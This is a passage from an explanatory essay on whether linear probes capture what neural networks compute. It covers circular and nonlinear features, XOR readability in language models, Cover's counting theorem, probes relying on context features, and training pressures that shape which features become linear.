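(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

They then moved that point to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activations with their averages. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing all the activations at that position. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do arithmetic with it.

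These circles are much weaker counterexamples than the onion code, because a linear probe can read both coordinates, and the day along with them. For a point (x, y) at angle θ, let the probe's score for day k be

x cos(2πk/7) + y sin(2πk/7) = cos(θ − 2πk/7).

The score is 1 for the correct day, 0.62 for the days on either side, and lower for the rest, so the highest score always identifies the day. A linear probe would fail on some other properties of the day, such as whether it is one of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because a single line can only separate an unbroken arc of the circle from the rest.

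Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They object to the idea that every feature has its own single direction. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which other researchers have found for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. A spiral doesn't prevent linear probes from working either, if the probes can read its coordinates.

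A circle can consist of several separate features instead of a single two-dimensional one. Prieto and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle in their networks for compressing lists of words, although each month was a separate feature, either present or absent. January appears in the same passages as December and February more often than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern, so the word counts already form a circle along their two main directions of variation. The circle remained after compression, and a linear decoder recovered the months from the compressed version with an R² of 0.98.

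This shows one way circles can arise, but not that the circles in Mistral 7B arose that way. Prieto and colleagues also found circles in a network trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where the inputs had no correlations to reproduce. That network needed sines and cosines to do its task. When they kept only the linearly readable sine and cosine coordinates, it was still 94% accurate, and when they removed only those coordinates, accuracy fell to 3%.

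Another of their results covers many more cases, but these are not necessarily counterexamples, because a linear decoder may fail to reproduce the values 0 and 1 closely while a linear probe can still tell whether a word is present. In one compression network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The network's own decoder reads each word with a single ReLU unit, and a threshold on the weighted sum inside that unit can detect the word as well as a threshold on its output can.

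### Complex features that are easy to overlook

A property can also be linearly readable and still go unnoticed. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about strings of bits. One answer was a linear function of the bits and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even on new strings, but in the layer just before the output, the linear answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

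The output layer read both answers linearly, so a linear probe with enough data could have done the same. But methods that treat variance as a sign of importance can miss the hard answer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, showed clear clusters for the easy answer and no obvious trace of the hard one. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their top five components before fitting a circular probe. This is a reasonable precaution against overfitting, but it could easily discard a feature like the hard answer.

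Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because networks can represent a nonlinear function in several ways that no linear map connects. For exclusive-or, for example, one layer might compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and another might compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). The answer is linearly readable from both layers. But the first layer has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the second has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so neither layer's activations determine the other's.

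This makes comparisons between networks unreliable. A network trained on both the easy and the hard question looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and networks trained only on the hard one didn't look especially similar even to each other. Linear probes avoid this problem if the researcher already knows which property to look for, but they don't help the researcher find out what else the network has computed.

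### Computing on encrypted activations

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much what a system computes can differ, in principle, from what can be read from its internal states. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the result of the same calculation on the unencrypted data.

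The two-bit example has a simple version of this. Write ⊕ for exclusive-or, and suppose the input contains two more random bits, k and m, that have nothing to do with the task. A network could store a ⊕ k and b ⊕ m instead of a and b, and keep k and m separately. It could then calculate

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ m) = (a ⊕ b) ⊕ (k ⊕ m).

The result is the comparison a ⊕ b, masked by k ⊕ m. If the next layer contains only this result and k ⊕ m, the two together determine whether a and b differ, but a linear softmax probe gets no information about this because the average activations are the same in either case. The network has still done the comparison, and only has to remove the mask before it produces its output. This method works only for exclusive-or, but fully homomorphic encryption can handle any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

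So a system need not keep its intermediate results in linearly readable form. But these schemes are weak evidence about what ordinary training produces, because people designed them to hide information, while a network gains nothing from hiding its intermediate results from a probe. Homomorphic encryption is also too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of inefficiency may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

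### The search in language models

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues considered the onion code and the circles, and wrote that there was no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model. A causal variable here is a quantity in a proposed algorithm that the model represents and uses.

Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, makes the most direct claim to have found a network that uses information no linear probe can read, although linear directions can also control the same behaviour. Linear control doesn't rule out a nonlinear variable, because an intervention on a linear feature may override a nonlinear one that was producing the behaviour, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out. But success with a nonlinear map isn't enough to show that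 such a variable exists, since flexible alignment maps can produce the right outputs even in untrained networks.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, describes another possible case. Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or past tense. To steer a model towards a task, Nadaf averaged its activations over prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average without them, and added the difference to the model's activations. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the model's output layer could not decode the answer from any intermediate layer. A nonlinear probe could decode the answer in five of those ten cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried worked in the other five.

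The five cases where only the nonlinear probe succeeded may not be counterexamples, because the linear readers in the comparison were weak. One was the output layer with its existing weights, and the other only rescaled and shifted each activation before applying that layer. A linear probe with weights trained for the task might have succeeded. Nadaf also applied the output layer to runs without steering, so in some cases the activations may not have contained the answer. Nadaf interprets the added vectors as carrying instructions for a computation rather than its answer, which would explain why steering worked anyway.

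*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on this question. Braun tested steering vectors on 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was less reliable when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped more along the steering direction. Braun suggests that the model may represent some of these behaviours nonlinearly. A behaviour that depends on several separate linear features could produce the same pattern.

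Lee and colleagues' survey reports that researchers found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B of relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may encode the rarer relations nonlinearly, or may not have learned them well.

Some theoretical work gives reasons to expect few counterexamples. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear probes in deep nonlinear models to constraints in their architecture. Such constraints may explain why the information a network uses tends strongly to be linearly readable, but they don't rule out nonlinear reading, because a single feed-forward block can test whether two bits are equal even when no linear probe can.

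### What would settle the question

To show that a language model uses information no linear probe can read, a researcher would first have to rule out other reasons for a probe's failure. The probe would need plenty of data and access to all the activations, not just their principal components. The researcher would also have to try other descriptions of the property, since changing the labels was enough to make a linear probe succeed in the Othello case. No one can try every description, so it would help to search directly for linear coordinates that control the property, as Csordás and colleagues did.

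The researcher would then have to show that the model uses the property. A nonlinear edit should change the output as predicted, including on inputs unlike those used to find the edit, and the best linear edit should fail to do so. The same procedure should also fail on an untrained copy of the model.

Even that would leave open whether the model had already computed the property, since a layer that contains only the bits a and b can pass tests of whether the network uses their exclusive-or. The most convincing evidence would be a property that a linear probe can read at one layer, cannot read at a later one, and can read again further on, with the output depending on the unreadable version. The small GRUs follow this pattern, since each symbol is readable when it arrives, unreadable in memory, and readable again when the network repeats it. In a transformer, the researcher would also have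 to rule out linearly readable copies elsewhere, because attention heads can fetch information from earlier positions.

Showing that a network uses only linearly readable information would be harder, because even if many linear probes succeed, the network may also use information that no linear probe can read. For a single task, a researcher could rebuild the activations from linearly readable features alone and check whether the network still performs as well. Prieto and colleagues came close to this with modular addition, but they could do so because they knew which few quantities the network needed. Doing the same for a whole language model would require a nearly complete list of the features it uses.

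## Can a linear probe read what the network has not computed?

A linear probe can also succeed on a property that the network never needed. It may fit the labels by chance because it has so many activations to weight, pick up a combination that the network's nonlinear units produce by accident, or predict the property from something that usually accompanies it. If such cases are common, a successful linear probe doesn't show that the network computed the property for any purpose.

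### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover (1965) counted the ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide n points in d dimensions into two classes. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent, the number is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

The proof adds one point at a time. For some divisions of the existing n points, every boundary that produces the division puts the new point on the same side, so the division still counts once. For the rest, one such boundary passes through the new point, and tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so one division becomes two. There are C(n, d−1) divisions of this second kind, because requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one. Therefore C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and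 the formula follows from C(1, d) = 2.

A probe's constant acts like an extra activation that always equals 1, so it raises d by one. For the four pairs of bits, n is 4 and d is 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings. These are all the possible labellings except exclusive-or and its reverse.

Of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, the share that a linear probe can fit equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. With at most d points, this probability is 1, so the probe can fit any labels, including random ones. With 2d points, it is exactly one half. The table, which ignores the constant, shows how quickly the share falls for d = 512, the number of activations in each layer of Othello-GPT.

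| Points | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 512 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1% |
| 1,200 | less than one in five million |

Testing on held-out data addresses much of this worry. A probe that fits random labels on 512 examples will do no better than guessing on new ones. The Othello probes also trained on far too many games for 512 weights to fit by chance.

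But a held-out test is much weaker if the new examples repeat the old ones in the respects that matter. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe could predict random tags in held-out sentences because most of the words had appeared in training. The number of distinct words matters there, not the number of examples.

A property that depends on two bits has only four distinct conditions, however many examples the researcher collects. If the average activations for these conditions don't all lie in one plane, then d, counting the constant, is at least 4. Since C(4, 4) = 16, a linear probe can separate the averages in all 16 possible ways. If activations also vary little within each condition, probes for all 16 labellings will pass a held-out test. With three bits there are eight conditions, and seven dimensions plus the constant are enough for all 256 labellings.

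Neuroscientists regard this as an advantage for the brain. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* notes that the number of classifications a linear decoder can make grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the neural code, which makes the code more versatile. But this versatility also makes a probe's results harder to interpret, because the system may not use most of those classifications.

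### Exclusive-or from random units

If a network stores two bits only as separate directions, the four conditions lie in a plane and a linear probe can't read their exclusive-or. A single nonlinear unit can be enough to change that. Let h be the unit's output. Any function of two bits is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab, and the weight on ab is

γ = h(0,0) − h(0,1) − h(1,0) + h(1,1).

If γ isn't zero, a probe that reads a, b and h can subtract the other terms to recover ab, and so can compute exclusive-or, which is a + b − 2ab.

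For example, suppose the unit's random weights are 0.7 and −1.2, so that h = ReLU(0.7a − 1.2b). Its output is 0.7 when a is 1 and b is 0, and zero otherwise. The weighted sum b − a + (2/0.7)h equals exclusive-or in all four cases, although nobody chose the unit for that purpose. A ReLU unit with no constant term allows such a sum whenever its two weights have opposite signs. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, half of all units meet this condition, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 99.9%.

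Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved a much more general result. If only a few features are present at a time, a wide enough layer of random ReLU units makes the product of every pair linearly readable. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 such products. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of units needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed, so halving ε takes about four times as many units.

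Their readout for a pair of features adds the units whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those with opposite signs. For weights from a standard normal distribution, with no other features present, the average outputs are as follows.

| Features present | Same-sign units | Opposite-sign units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
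| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are present, their contributions reinforce each other in the first group of units and partly cancel in the second. Multiplying the difference between the two groups by about 2.1 gives ab. Other active features add noise, which shrinks as the readout averages over more units.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute such products for every pair of 100 inputs, and found a similar pattern of readout weights even with the first layer frozen at random values. The brain may also get some combinations from random connections. In the task described in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, the direction of the reward is the exclusive-or of two cues. A linear decoder can't read that direction from cells that each respond to only one cue, but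 can from cells that respond to a nonlinear mixture of both. According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, random connections are enough to produce mixed responses in model neurons, though producing a full set this way takes many more neurons than the minimum.

These by-products may be too faint for the network to use. In the one-unit example, the probe multiplies h by −2/γ, so if γ is tiny, the probe magnifies any noise in h. Hänni and colleagues therefore distinguish merely separable features, whose classes can be arbitrarily close together, from features that a weighted sum can recover to within a fixed error. They prove that the product of two merely separable features may remain inseparable even after another layer of units, so the network may be unable to build on them. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of feature it has found.

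### Exclusive-ors in a language model

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) looked for accidental combinations of features in LLaMA-2-13B. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often also represents their exclusive-or, even when the exclusive-or has no obvious use. Marks thought this very unlikely and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported it.

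The inputs were 3,000 statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", half contained "not", and some were true and others false. Marks trained linear probes on layer 14's 5,120 activations at the final full stop for 2,400 of the statements, and tested them on the other 600. One probe was trained to detect an exclusive-or, which was true when the statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. A model has no obvious reason to compute this, yet the probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried.

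These probes had fewer training examples than activations, so they could probably have fitted any labels, but that wouldn't explain their success on statements outside the training set. The random split also introduced a bias, but it lowers scores, so it can't explain the high ones. If half of all the statements about India are true, but more than half of those in the training set are, then fewer than half of those in the test set are true. A probe that learns to associate India with true statements will then do worse than chance on the test set, as some of Marks's probes for other properties did. As a check, Marks repeated the experiments with 10,000 inputs that combined random text with pairs of unrelated words.

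Marks also shuffled the model's weights. Linear probes could still read the name and the "not" from the shuffled model, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two was at most 75%, which a probe can reach by outputting "yes" whenever either is present. Random units weren't enough here, which is consistent with Hänni and colleagues' theorem because it assumes a sufficiently wide layer and clean inputs. In one commenter's simulation, random ReLU networks made exclusive-or readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

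Something about the trained model therefore seems to matter, but the exclusive-or itself need not be useful to the model. Marks favors the explanation that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of a and b. For example, a useful feature is "is Michael Jordan", which is the product of "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan". If the model represents all three, a linear probe can combine them to get the exclusive-or of the two name features. For an arbitrary pair, a probe might add up weak signals from many such features.

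Another commenter suggested that the features interfere with each other. If the same attention heads help to compute both, their attention is divided between the two, so the model represents a slightly differently when b is present. If this difference is systematic, γ is nonzero. Others proposed that the combinations are useful. Early layers might compute many of them in case later layers need one, and the model might handle negation by combining other features with "not".

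Marks's finding may not be general. A commenter who tried a similar experiment on a different model, using product reviews, could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. In the small model Pythia-70m, other commenters read the exclusive-or with more than 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at one stage of training. All of these experiments, including Marks's, were quick and informal.

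If arbitrary exclusive-ors were as prominent as the features themselves, linear probes would often break on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on examples where b is always 0. On those examples, a and the exclusive-or are identical, so the probe uses both. If the model stores a at scale 1 and the exclusive-or at scale λ, the probe's score is proportional to

a + λ²(a ⊕ b).

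In training, the two classes are 1 + λ² apart. When b changes to 1, the exclusive-or becomes 1 − a, and the gap shrinks to 1 − λ². If λ is 1, the gap disappears and the probe does no better than chance. If λ is ½, the gap falls from 1.25 to 0.75, but the original threshold still separates the classes.

Marks's results fit a small λ. A probe for truth trained on statements that began with "Alice:" also worked on those that began with "Bob:", though probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. The name and the "not" also appeared among the three directions of greatest variation in the activations, while their exclusive-or appeared only after the sixth. Newgas gives another reason why probes generalise. In one example, reading a bit requires weights no larger than 4, but reading an exclusive-or requires a weight of about 13. The usual penalties on large weights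 therefore make a probe more likely to read the bit, although Newgas notes that some settings can reverse this.

### Reading the neighbours instead

A probe can also do well by reading something the network did compute, or just copied, that predicts the property. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, suspected that this happens when probes appear to find grammar. ("Linear" in their title refers to the order of words in a sentence. Their probes had a hidden layer of 64 units.)

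In one experiment, probes had to identify a word's neighbours from the activations for that word alone, choosing among 8,282 words. In BERT, they identified the next word 62.3% of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. At the embedding layer, before BERT has mixed in any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

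A probe for parts of speech could rely on neighbouring words. The word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, and a probe can learn that rule from labelled examples whether or not the network represents nouns. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this explanation the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who claims to have found grammar in a network should be able to reject it.

The usual baselines don't rule out that a linear probe is reading something the network has not computed. Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise, and word embeddings contain no context for it to exploit. Random networks do mix in neighbouring words, but a trained network may preserve those words better, so a probe could score higher on it even if it represents no grammar.

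Weakening the probe didn't help either. With few training examples, it did better on BERT's embeddings than on BERT's middle layers, which should have had their biggest advantage then if BERT had made grammatical relations easy to read. A similar experiment on ELMo showed how much dimension can affect such comparisons. Joining each word embedding to a copy of itself added no information, but it made the embeddings do better than ELMo's first layer when the probe had fewer than about 2,000 training examples.

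Kunz and Kuhlmann showed that a shortcut was available, but not that probes use it. A linear probe can use context only by adding up separate contributions from neighbouring words. It can't apply a rule that depends on a particular combination of neighbours unless the network has already combined them. This makes linear probes somewhat safer as evidence of what the network has computed, but the summed contributions could still predict a property like part of speech fairly well.

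In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced what linear probes read. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B with an approximation built from more interpretable features, then calculated how much each feature contributed to a probe's score. The examples they chose for their toxicity probe were meant to separate toxic intent from offensive words, but much of the probe's score still came from first-layer features that respond to insults and slurs.

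Their other probes also relied on clues. The most informative feature for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. One feature for truthfulness responds to place names, which is consistent with a dataset that contains false statements about capital cities. A feature for multi-step reasoning responds to questions that offer a choice between two options. It appeared in the analysis of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the prompts that required only recall.

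Palit and colleagues then removed features that contributed to the probe but not to the model's next word. This cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without ever changing the next word. They conclude that the model represents concepts and produces words by separate mechanisms. That overstates the result, because they had selected features that contributed little to the next word. When they removed features that contributed to both the probe and the next word, the next word changed in 38% of cases.

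### Does training favour useful combinations?

The best reply to these worries is that a network has limited room, and training determines what it keeps. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argued in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token prediction with softmax and cross-entropy, together with the tendencies of gradient descent, promotes linear representations. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) goes further by predicting which combinations become linear.

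The theory assumes a fixed set of possible interactions between features, such as the product ab, and a layer with too few dimensions to keep them all. Training then favors interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, their priority depends on commonness multiplied by usefulness. For example, if commonness is measured as frequency and usefulness as bits saved, an interaction that occurs in 10% of contexts and saves 0.2 bits each time would score 0.02. It would take priority over one that occurs in 1% of contexts and saves 1 bit, which would score 0.01.

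The law doesn't apply to individual interactions when they overlap, as they usually do. The theory instead picks out a subspace after whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction varies equally and none are correlated. The result doesn't depend on how researchers name or divide up the interactions. In artificial tasks, trained transformers and pretrained language models, the directions the theory picked out became the most linearly readable. In the controlled experiments, they were also the most effective for steering the model.

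If this is right, linear readability is evidence of usefulness, because useful combinations are more likely to survive. That would explain why a probe's success is so often meaningful. But useless combinations can also survive where there is room. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions may leave space for a faint trace of whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. Under this theory, that combination would have low priority, which fits its small share of the variation.

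Other explanations are still possible. Lee and colleagues mention evidence that features become linear when words often occur together in the training data, but say that nobody has established whether this co-occurrence is a cause. If frequency alone made features linear, their linearity would be much weaker evidence of purpose than if frequency and usefulness together did.

### Computed, or computed for use

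In a minimal sense, a network has computed a property if its own nonlinear units made the property linearly readable. By this standard, a network with a random layer has computed exclusive-or. A network has computed a property for use only if the property became readable because it helped the network do its task. The usual argument for linear probes supports the minimal claim, but researchers often want to show that the network computed the property for use.

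A network can also compute a feature before it uses it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked why transformers compute features that don't help to predict the next token. They identified three reasons a feature may develop at a given position during training. It may directly help to predict the next token. It may help with later predictions, because attention heads at later positions can retrieve it. They call this pre-caching. Or it may be useful at some other position and also appear at this one because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. They call this circuit sharing.

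Rofin and colleagues tested this by removing sources of training pressure. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of whichever tokens had been most frequent in the first. Knowing the most frequent token doesn't help a network predict the first half, but linear probes could read it there. The researchers then trained networks in which later errors couldn't influence earlier activations and the two halves of the sequence had separate weights. The most frequent token became much harder to read in the first half. Nothing in training pushed these networks to compute it there, so whatever the probes could still read was probably a by-product.

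They also returned to Othello, where at any point in a game some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap grew with depth. For these squares, the direct pressure from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive effects. Training therefore pushed the network to represent the whole board, including the parts irrelevant to the next move.

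The same approach could show whether a language model computes a particular exclusive-or for use. Researchers could train two copies of a model on different sets of texts, with two independent markers, a and b, appearing as often in one set as in the other. In the first set, a later word would depend on whether the markers differ, while in the second, one later word would depend on a and another on b. Both copies would need the markers, but only the first would need their exclusive-or. If linear probes read the exclusive-or equally well from both copies, with an equally wide gap between the classes, it would be a by-product. If they read it much better from the first, its usefulness must explain the difference. An untrained copy would show how much random units contribute, and ablating the exclusive-or could confirm that the trained model relies on it.

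Training large models repeatedly is too expensive for most researchers. Rofin and colleagues instead removed features from the trained Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next prediction. The ratio of these effects helps to distinguish pre-caching from direct use, but it can't identify a by-product, because two negligible effects can have any ratio.
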